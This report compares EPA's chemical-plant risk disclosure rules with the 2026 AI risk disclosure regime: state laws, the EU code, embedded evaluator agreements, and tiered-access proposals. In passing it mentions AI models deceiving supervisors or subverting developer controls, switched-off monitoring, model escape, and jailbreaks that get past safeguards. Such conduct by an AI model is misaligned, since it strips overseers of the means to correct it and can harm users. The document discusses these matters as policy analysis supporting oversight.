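EPA opened its Public Data Tool on 1 March 2024, ten days before it published the new rule. The rule did not require the tool, which EPA created as a separate policy. EPA reasoned that the 1999 Act restricted only the OCA and that the agency had chosen to withhold the rest of the plans.

According to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), an alliance of health, labour and environmental groups, the tool showed each plant's name, address, parent company, programme level and regulated chemicals. It linked to safety data sheets, which explain how to handle a chemical and what to do if it escapes. The accident history gave the causes and effects of each accident and the changes the plant made afterwards. For emergency planning, the tool gave contact details for local agencies and a few yes-or-no answers. Users could switch between a list and a map and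 search for plants in their own zip code, according to the Environmental Justice Health Alliance.

The tool left out the OCA and any ranking based on it. A resident near the invented plant could have used the map to find the plant, learn that it held a toxic gas and read about its past accidents, but not to learn that a release might travel five miles. The coalition's list also does not include the quantity of each chemical, though EPA had posted quantities in 2000.

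### How the tool came down

On 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump returned to office, 16 trade associations wrote to EPA's new head, Lee Zeldin, asking for the immediate removal of the data tool and a meeting about the 2024 rule. They included the American Petroleum Institute, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council, which was called the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1999. The council published the letter as *ACC RMP Coalition Letter to Lee Zeldin*.

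The associations objected that anyone with an internet connection could see plants' chemical inventories and safety procedures. They pointed out that more than 90 percent of the chemicals in EPA's programme were also on a Department of Homeland Security list of chemicals that criminals might misuse. Such overlap is expected, because a gas that could kill a plant's neighbours in an accident could also be used to kill them deliberately. It confirms that the chemicals are dangerous but doesn't show how much a map of the plants would help an attacker.

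Emails that the Sierra Club obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show how quickly the associations reached the right officials. Sloan sent the letter to three of them the day after it was dated (*Trade Association Letter on RMP Rule*, 2025). Steven Cook, a senior official in the EPA office that runs the programme, and Ryan Jackson, a vice-president of the American Chemistry Council, discussed whether to talk by telephone or in person (*Risk Management Plan regulation*, 2025).

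In March EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. Zeldin said the rule had ignored national security experts and made plants "more vulnerable to attack". EPA then shut the tool down late on Friday 18 April, according to Coming Clean's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) presents the shutdown as a concession to lobbyists. The order of events fits that account, but EPA says only that the tool is offline while the agency evaluates and improves it.

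The coalition replied on 24 April in a letter signed by a chemical safety consultant and 11 organisations, including two large unions, the United Steelworkers and the United Auto Workers. They wrote that Congress and EPA had already decided these facts could be public, and that removing them would not improve security. They also argued, as supporters of disclosure had in 1999, that the most reliable protection against an attack is to have less at a plant that could be attacked.

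### What EPA proposed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to repeal the duty to answer requests, which had not yet taken effect. EPA would instead publish nearly the same facts through a new version of the data tool. The tool would have no map, but it would provide the names of each plant's regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, the plant's accident history, some emergency response information and the dates of emergency exercises.

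| | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | 2024 data tool | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the information | Anyone | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who provides it | The plant, within 45 days | The plant, within 45 days | EPA, online | EPA, online |
| How to find a plant | Know which plant to ask | Know which plant to ask | Map or list, including by zip code | Search by county or plant name |

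Some people would benefit more from the 2026 proposal than from the 2024 rule. Residents ten miles from the paper mill could look it up, nobody would have to wait 45 days, and plants would not keep records of who had asked. But plants would no longer have to translate the information, tell their neighbours that it exists, or disclose decisions not to update old equipment to meet a newer safety standard.

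EPA says a county search would be enough for anyone within six miles of a plant. That is doubtful near a county line, where a resident might live a mile from a plant in the next county and not think to search there. In Harris County, Texas, which had 201 plants in 2000, a resident would get a long list and no map showing which plants were close. EPA's list of what the tool would contain does not mention addresses.

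People who want to know more could contact their local emergency planning committee (LEPC), whose name and telephone number would appear in the tool. But EPA cites a 2023 survey that counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so roughly a third of the telephone numbers might be useless. EPA responds that publishing the contact details would at least help reveal which committees do not function.

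EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. It could run the same reduced tool without writing it into the rule, and a later administration could then remove the tool without a new rule. Or it could close the tool permanently, and people would again have to get the information through reading rooms, state and local officials, and freedom-of-information requests.

EPA does not seem to favour sending people back to the reading rooms. In the same notice, it says the rooms are few, even in large states, and generally far from the plants people want to read about, much as commenters had predicted in 2000. It still considers the rooms necessary for the OCA. It also gives the limit for each visitor as ten plants a year, but the rule allows ten a month.

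### The evidence on security

EPA says removing the map and limiting the search would balance openness against security, but the only evidence of danger it offers is the Department of Justice's 2000 assessment. Most of the other evidence in its notice points the other way. EPA writes that it knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan data to more crime or more deliberate releases. It adds that the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) has published facts about plants and their chemicals without increasing security risks.

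EPA also cites Iaiani and colleagues, who collected 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. Excluding pipelines and transport, they found no terrorist attack on a processing plant in North America since the 1970s. In 2024 EPA had made the broader claim that there had been no deliberate incidents of any kind in the industries it regulates. That claim appears to conflict with the federal investigators' conclusion that someone set the fire at West on purpose.

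The 2000 assessment is weak support for removing the map, because the Department of Justice wrote it about posting the OCA. The department did find that collecting public facts in one place helps an attacker, and EPA now applies this finding to the whole plan. But in August 2000, when they already had the assessment, EPA and the department left plants' names, addresses and chemicals online.

The proposed limits would also do little to stop someone from compiling a national list. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so a simple program that searched one county a second would finish in about 52 minutes, unless EPA blocked automated searches. The limits would be a greater obstacle to a resident who does not know the name of the nearest plant.

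The tool was online for only 13 months, too short to show how dangerous it was. The copies of the plans on RTK-Net are better evidence because they were available for much longer without any known attack, but they cannot rule out a small risk.

EPA treats missing evidence differently depending on the subject. It proposes to repeal safety duties because no data show that they prevent accidents, but it also proposes to restrict the map without data showing that the map leads to attacks. People had already copied the map's data by the time EPA removed the tool. This weakens the case for extra caution about attacks, which may otherwise be justified because EPA cannot recall copied data.

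### The comments of May 2026

Chernila and Pacenza (2026) made several of these points in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, on behalf of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and technologists. They wrote that EPA had not substantiated its security claim. The 2000 assessment assumed that terrorists might attack chemical plants because they could not obtain weapons of mass destruction, and both terrorism and the internet have changed a great deal since then.

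The assessment is not wrong just because it is old. Online maps and satellite pictures have made it easier to choose a target with or without EPA's tool, so the tool probably adds less to the danger than it would have in 2000.

The Department of Justice had warned that an attack that injured even a small proportion of the people near one of these plants would be among the worst terrorist incidents in American history. Chernila and Pacenza's comment also argues that if EPA accepts this warning, it has a reason to strengthen the safety rules, yet it proposes to weaken them. The proposal would end a requirement for some 1,500 existing plants to study safer technologies, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. New processes would still need such a study.

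In 1996 EPA relied on publicity instead of requiring plants to study safer measures. In 2026 it proposed to reduce publicity and drop the studies for existing plants. Its reasons included cost and the danger that a redesign would introduce new hazards. EPA estimated that carrying out the safer measures would cost companies about $169 million a year, and that the measures would have to cut the cost of accidents by at least 60 percent to pay for themselves.

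The information duties cost much less, about $12.8 million a year by EPA's estimate. Chernila and Pacenza divide this among 11,510 plants to get $1,112 each. They compare that figure with the billions of dollars that some owners earn, but the comparison is a little unfair for a small town's waterworks. Still, EPA expects the entire proposal to save small local governments an average of only $2,150 each over ten years, so the information duties cannot be a large burden on them either.

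Chernila and Pacenza also complained that commenters had to judge changes to a website they could no longer use. This is reasonable, though EDGI was better placed than most because it had its own copy of the plans. Their example of a Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, is less convincing. After an explosion there in March 2026, they wrote that neighbours and emergency responders had no access to the refinery's plan because EPA had taken it offline. Neighbours had lost the easiest way to see the plan, but state and local officials could still get it from EPA.

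EPA also argued that many plants already had successful safety programmes, noting that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, replied in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that 335 accidents in those years had affected people or property outside the plant. It added that the figures could not show what the 2024 rule would achieve because they predated it. For the same reason, they cannot show whether the data tool made plants safer.

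When EPA consulted on the 2024 rule, industry groups objected that the agency had no evidence the information duties would work, that the six-mile limit was arbitrary, and that terrorists or hackers could use the information. They also said the duties repeated the 1986 right-to-know law, under which residents can already ask a local committee for a plant's inventory. That argument would be stronger if more of the committees were active. However, EPA counted some trade associations among the rule's supporters.

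EPA's view of the benefits is closer to its critics' than the proposal might suggest. It cites a review by Boyce and colleagues, who found that any education before an emergency improved people's knowledge and their intention to act. It also repeats its finding from 2000 that public disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. EPA gives these as reasons to have a data tool but does not explain why they would not also apply to a map.

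### Data that the 1999 Act left public

In 1998 the FBI was willing to let EPA post the plans without the offsite consequence analysis (OCA), and Congress made the same distinction in 1999. In their 2025 letter, the trade associations asked EPA to withhold information that Congress had left public. They repeated the FBI's argument about a searchable national database, but the database they objected to did not include the distances and population figures that had worried the FBI most.

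If the danger comes from combining facts, it is hard to decide where the restrictions should stop. A list of plants and chemicals is less useful to an attacker than a list of worst cases, and a list of plants alone is less useful still, but each makes choosing a target a little easier. The 1999 Act avoided this problem by naming the restricted sections of the form.

The Act exempted only the OCA from the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can still request the other sections and publish what EPA sends. That law also requires agencies to post records online when people have requested them three or more times and are likely to do so again. The coalition argued that this obliges EPA to restore the tool, and EPA acknowledged in 2022 that not making the data public might break the law.

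Private groups published the information themselves before EPA decided. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) had copied the plans from the tool in late 2024, and it put them online as a searchable database, *Risk Management Plans*, with 25,416 records. In September 2025 the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters added the plants to its online map of chemical accidents. The map shows how close each plant is to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*.

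Unlike EPA's map, the coalition's map shows nearby schools and hospitals. The Department of Justice had considered these among the items most useful to an attacker, and EPA keeps that part of each plan on paper. The coalition could publish its map because the 1999 Act does not bind private groups and anyone can measure the distance from a plant to a school.

The removal therefore hurt residents who look only on EPA's website more than it hindered an attacker, as in 2001, when OMB Watch kept a copy online. EDGI's copy will also become less reliable as plants open, close and change their chemicals. It was probably fairly current when the group made it, because plants that first filed in 1999 and kept to the five-year cycle would have updated their plans in 2024.

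### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

EPA extended the comment period by a month, to 11 May 2026. It had expected to issue a final rule in late 2026, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane still expected one by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). On its web page about access to the plans, last updated on 22 July, EPA said that the tool was offline and that the agency would review the comments and provide an update when it had news of the final rule.

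The White House has to review a rule this costly before EPA can issue it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 173 rules under review on 22 October, and this one was not among them.

Several states and industry groups sued over the 2024 rule in May 2024, in Oklahoma v. EPA. Some industry groups also petitioned EPA to reconsider the rule, but EPA refused in December 2024, a month before the change of administration. The 2026 proposal would give these challengers much of what they wanted. Its opponents cannot ask a court to overturn it until EPA makes it final. Unless EPA finalises the proposal before 10 May 2027, plants will have to start answering their neighbours' requests.

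## Who can see AI risk information in 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the risks of the most advanced AI models, so developers in the United States do not file standard plans with a federal agency as chemical plants do. As of December 2026, outsiders depend on a California law, a European code of practice, and contracts between developers and the evaluators they invite for information about these risks. A New York law takes effect in January 2027.

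### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

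A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The framework describes procedures, including the tests the company has promised to run, but not the results.

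The findings go in a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer covered by the law must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any.

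The developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction.

The law requires only summaries, and this may matter more than redaction. Suppose a company runs 40 tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and three give worrying results. It could probably report in one paragraph that it ran the tests, that a few raised concerns, and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. Because the details of the three tests were never in the document, the company would have nothing to redact or justify. It could not say that all 40 tests had gone well, because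 the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot encouraged many users to harm themselves, one at a time, that would fall outside the definition, and the company would not have to publish what it knew.

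New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give the public little new information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that her amendments brought the Act into line with California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework, and all developers covered by the Act will have to publish a transparency report when they release a model. The report's basic contents, listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, are almost the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets and for other reasons.

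The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

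A company could therefore sign the European code and publish very little, whereas California requires at least a summary for every new model. Europeans can read the Californian reports too, because they are on public websites. The AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, and to give technical information to businesses that build the models into their own products.

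### What governments receive in confidence

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and they never release some models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. Sharing a model with an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count as a release.

For models in internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment. It sends these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, lets its staff use it for research from then on, and releases it in July. On the standard schedule, the state would receive two summaries before the release. The public would get its first report on the model in July, or none if the company never released the model.

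The public cannot request the summaries either, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. State officials may pass some other confidential reports, such as those from whistleblowers, to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not cover the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals for safety incidents, but the law does not require anything similar for internal use.

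Even the state officials who see these filings get only a summary written by the company. They could notice if a company stopped filing or changed its conclusions, but would have difficulty telling whether a reassuring conclusion was correct. By contrast, the 1999 Act gave state emergency officials the same pages that chemical plants had filed with EPA.

European officials should see more. Signatories of the code give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They may redact the model reports only where national security law requires it, not for commercial reasons. The Commission can also demand further documents and, in some circumstances, access to the model. But the EU's rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market, so a model it uses only in its own research may never appear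 in these reports. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

New York will require developers to file disclosures with the state as well as publish documents. The Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and has broad power to make rules under it, so what officials will see may still change.

Three proposals in Congress would give federal officials more access to AI risk information. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need to see enough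 evidence to decide. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the most access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's publication requirements should remain in force if one passes.

### METR's access to Anthropic

No American law gives outside evaluators the right to examine a company's models or records. Companies that sign the European code commit to outside evaluation of their most capable models, with exceptions, but they choose the evaluator. Evaluators get their most detailed access through private agreements, which the company can decline to renew.

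On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use the company's internal tools.

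Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which covers almost everything an evaluator would enter a company to see. METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material.

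METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of what it means. This requires a lot of trust, because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

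The same kind of agreement can let the public see much more. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of AI agents working inside the companies. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research also shows how a competitor could do so.

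A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence about risk can cause arguments (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly promised them editorial freedom. One worry was that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

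Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

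Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the raw "chain of thought", the text a model produces while working through a problem. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

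OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

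Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This effectively gives OpenAI a veto on the subject, although Transluce otherwise controls what its report says. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving the people who supervise it, it could report this to the board committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but not to the public. It could say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, which might alert a careful reader to a problem without revealing what it was.

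Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Under the main conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

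Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentioned that a system for monitoring the models had been switched off for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and describe how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company withhold facts that its employees remember but no one recorded.

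By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could still say so publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It can sample saved versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records for that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire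 may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its role gives the public less information than the other three do.

### An inspection room for training data

The closest thing to a reading room in the AI industry came out of a copyright dispute. Authors who sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco wanted to know whether it had trained its models on their books. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on rules for inspecting the training data, and the court adopted them as an order.

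Under the order, the authors' lawyers and experts could examine the training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification, sign a log and agree to keep what they saw confidential. They could not bring phones, cameras or other recording devices into the room. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

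These terms are stricter than those of EPA's reading rooms, where visitors may write down the figures and publish them. The order also gave access to only one side in a lawsuit, and only for that case. The arrangement shows that a developer can let opponents inspect very large and valuable files under supervision. But the files were evidence about copyright, and no court or agency has set up a similar room where the public can read about a model's dangers.

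### Access by reader

The table shows who can see AI risk information in December 2026, excluding access through subpoenas and other special legal demands. "By contract" means that evaluators' access depends on their contracts, not that they have a right to it.

| Information | Public | Governments | Evaluators and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published in California, with redactions | The AI Office gets the full version from signatories of the EU code | Same as the public, or more by contract |
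| Test results for a released model | Summary | The AI Office gets a fuller report from signatories | By contract |
| Detailed test evidence for a released model, such as transcripts | No right | The European Commission can demand it for models on the EU market | By contract; the company can seek redactions before publication |
| Company's assessment of risk from internal use | No right | California gets a confidential summary | By contract |
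| Detailed test evidence for a model never released | No right | No general right | By contract only, so no one outside the company has a right to see it; Transluce may not publish its results |
| Training data | General summary under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission can demand information for models on the EU market | Opponents in a lawsuit, if a court orders inspection |

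## A reading-room system applied to AI risk information

No published proposal appears to apply the 1999 Act to AI, or to call for reading rooms where the public could study AI risk information. Existing comparisons with chemical regulation are more general. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) searched systematically for US precedents for regulating advanced AI and identified EPA as one of several relevant agencies. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to industrial compounds that persist in the environment. It also argues that every analogy for AI is an argument about who should be in charge. The chemical precedent put a federal agency in charge of access, so adopting it for AI would mean not leaving decisions about access to developers.

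Several researchers have published schemes for giving different readers different amounts of AI risk information. Comparisons with chemical plants are untested inferences unless they are attributed to a named author.

### Published schemes for tiered access

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report to governments, independent experts and other developers that also report. All three groups would receive test results, incident reports and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but only governments would learn about training methods, training data and forthcoming models. The public would receive nothing directly. A competitor could learn that a model could help with weapons development, but not what hardware the company had used to train it. This division protects trade secrets more than it keeps dangerous details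 from attackers, which is almost the reverse of how the 2000 rule sorted the OCA.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release would normally have to publish the tests behind the claim. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven experts would examine the tests and publish a statement on whether they were adequate. If even the panel could not see the evidence, the researchers could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that the model was safe. The 1999 Act restricted who could read a plant's evidence, but it did not restrict what the plant could claim based on it.

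*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a similar system with four levels of disclosure: public, redacted, open to vetted researchers who want to replicate the work, and delayed. Researchers who delay publication would have to announce at once what they were holding back and why.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a reading room, the "clean rooms" used in merger negotiations. These are isolated physical or digital spaces where approved staff can analyse a company's secrets. In AI auditing, they would serve auditors, not the public. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a counterpart to EPA's database of plans, a national register to which developers would report each advanced model before releasing it.

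Other tiered schemes control who may use a model rather than who may see information about its risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, would let anyone use weak models anonymously and reserve the most capable ones for vetted organisations. A developer could follow that scheme and still publish nothing about its tests.

### How the categories of 2000 apply to AI

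In 2000 the Department of Justice sorted OCA items into estimates of harm, details of the release, and safeguards. Accident histories were in a different part of the plan, which Congress left public. AI risk information fits these four categories, but the sensitive items fall under different ones than they do for chemical plants.

| Kind of information | Chemical plants in August 2000 | AI counterpart | Danger of publishing the AI version |
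|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of harm | Kept on paper | How much a model raises a novice's chance of success | Usually low if given as a total |
| Details useful to an attacker | Mostly kept on paper | Test questions, helpful answers, the steps where the model helped most | Very high |
| Safeguards | Posted online | Filters, monitoring and known ways around them | Low in outline, high for a weakness that still works |
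| Past incidents | Posted online | Harm, near misses and failed safeguards | Usually low once the developer has fixed the cause |

A government that copied the decisions of 2000 would therefore withhold some of the wrong things. The distance and population figures were sensitive because an attacker could use them to choose among 15,000 plants. An attacker could use an estimate of how much a model helps novices only to choose a model, which matters little because there are few leading models and the attacker can try the public ones. The main exception is a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it after learning that it is dangerous.

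Information about safeguards, by contrast, is riskier to disclose for AI than for chemical plants. Reading that a plant has a dike around its tank doesn't enable a neighbour to remove it, but someone who reads about a working jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, can use it immediately from anywhere.

A developer can often fix a jailbreak much faster than a plant can replace a tank, so delaying disclosure makes more sense here than permanently restricting it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* proposes a two-tier system, based on practice in cybersecurity, in which developers would tell policymakers about jailbreaks, and tell users and the wider public when it is safe to do so. According to the article, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, and many existing channels require them to sign overly broad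 confidentiality agreements.

Governments are more secretive about AI incidents than Congress was about chemical accidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new Commerce Department official, according to a summary by Representative Trahan's office (2026). Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report near misses, which the public AI Incident Database does not track. But a plant's accident history was one of the most useful parts of its plan for judging the actual danger, and there is little reason to keep an AI incident secret for years after the developer has fixed its cause.

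### A model that helps novices

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model gives novices meaningful help with a dangerous task. It recruits 200 volunteers and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half of them use the model and half use only a search engine. In the model group, 24 of 100 succeed, compared with 8 of 100 in the search engine group.

The difference is 16 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error is about

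2 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 points, so the true effect probably lies between 6 and 26 points. The company decides that this is meaningful help. It adds safeguards, finds that they block 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and writes a report recommending release.

A system modelled on the 1999 Act, with a separate government tier, might divide the report like this:

| Reader | What the reader gets | Conditions |
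|---|---|---|
| Public | The general kind of danger, both success rates, the margin of error, the version tested, how often the safeguards failed, and the reasons for release | None; posted online |
| Reading-room visitor | How the company recruited volunteers and scored them, its full argument for release, and any disagreement from outside reviewers | Identification; notes but no copies |
| Approved researcher | Each volunteer's result, the scoring rules, and transcripts without the dangerous parts | Secure computer; may publish conclusions |
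| Government only | Answers that gave real help, results for each step of the task, and requests that got past the safeguards | Specialist staff with secure systems |

The public summary would show that the model tripled novices' success rate, a figure that wouldn't help anyone carry out the task. Like the OCA, the summary would leave out how likely harm is. The model without safeguards would add about 16 successes if 100 novices attempted the real task and the result held for them, but none if nobody attempted it.

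The results for each step belong in the most restricted tier because they show where novices usually get stuck and the model gets them through. Hiding only the most sensitive of these results would not work. Suppose the task has five steps and the model raises success by an average of 15 points per step. If the approved researchers saw that average and a gain of 5 points on each of four steps, they could work out the fifth:

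5 × 15 − 4 × 5 = 55 points.

EPA and the Department of Justice had the same "mosaic" problem when they decided not to post the release rate alongside the duration.

Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the evidence in an invented paper in much the same way. The paper's claim that a model stays below a danger threshold rests on 2,400 sensitive test questions, so it goes to the confidential panel. A rise in refusals from 71 to 94 percent on a public test stays public. The paper also reports that problems did not grow over 90 days of monitoring, but outsiders cannot check this, so it counts only as background. Under this rule, the company in the novice study could not tell the public that its safeguards were adequate unless an independent reviewer had seen the 20 requests that got through.

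The reading-room tier is the hardest to justify. Anyone with a driving licence could copy the file by hand and publish the notes, so it could not include anything dangerous in itself. A file that meets that standard is usually safe to post online. The company might prefer the room for commercial reasons, but the 1999 Act restricted the OCA because of terrorism, not to protect trade secrets.

### What might transfer

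Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has been unreliable, a problem that a compulsory public summary would address. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve developers had committed to publishing their risk assessments on a continuing basis. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) warns that companies may become less open as models improve, because delays cost more and revealing dangerous capabilities does more harm to their reputations.

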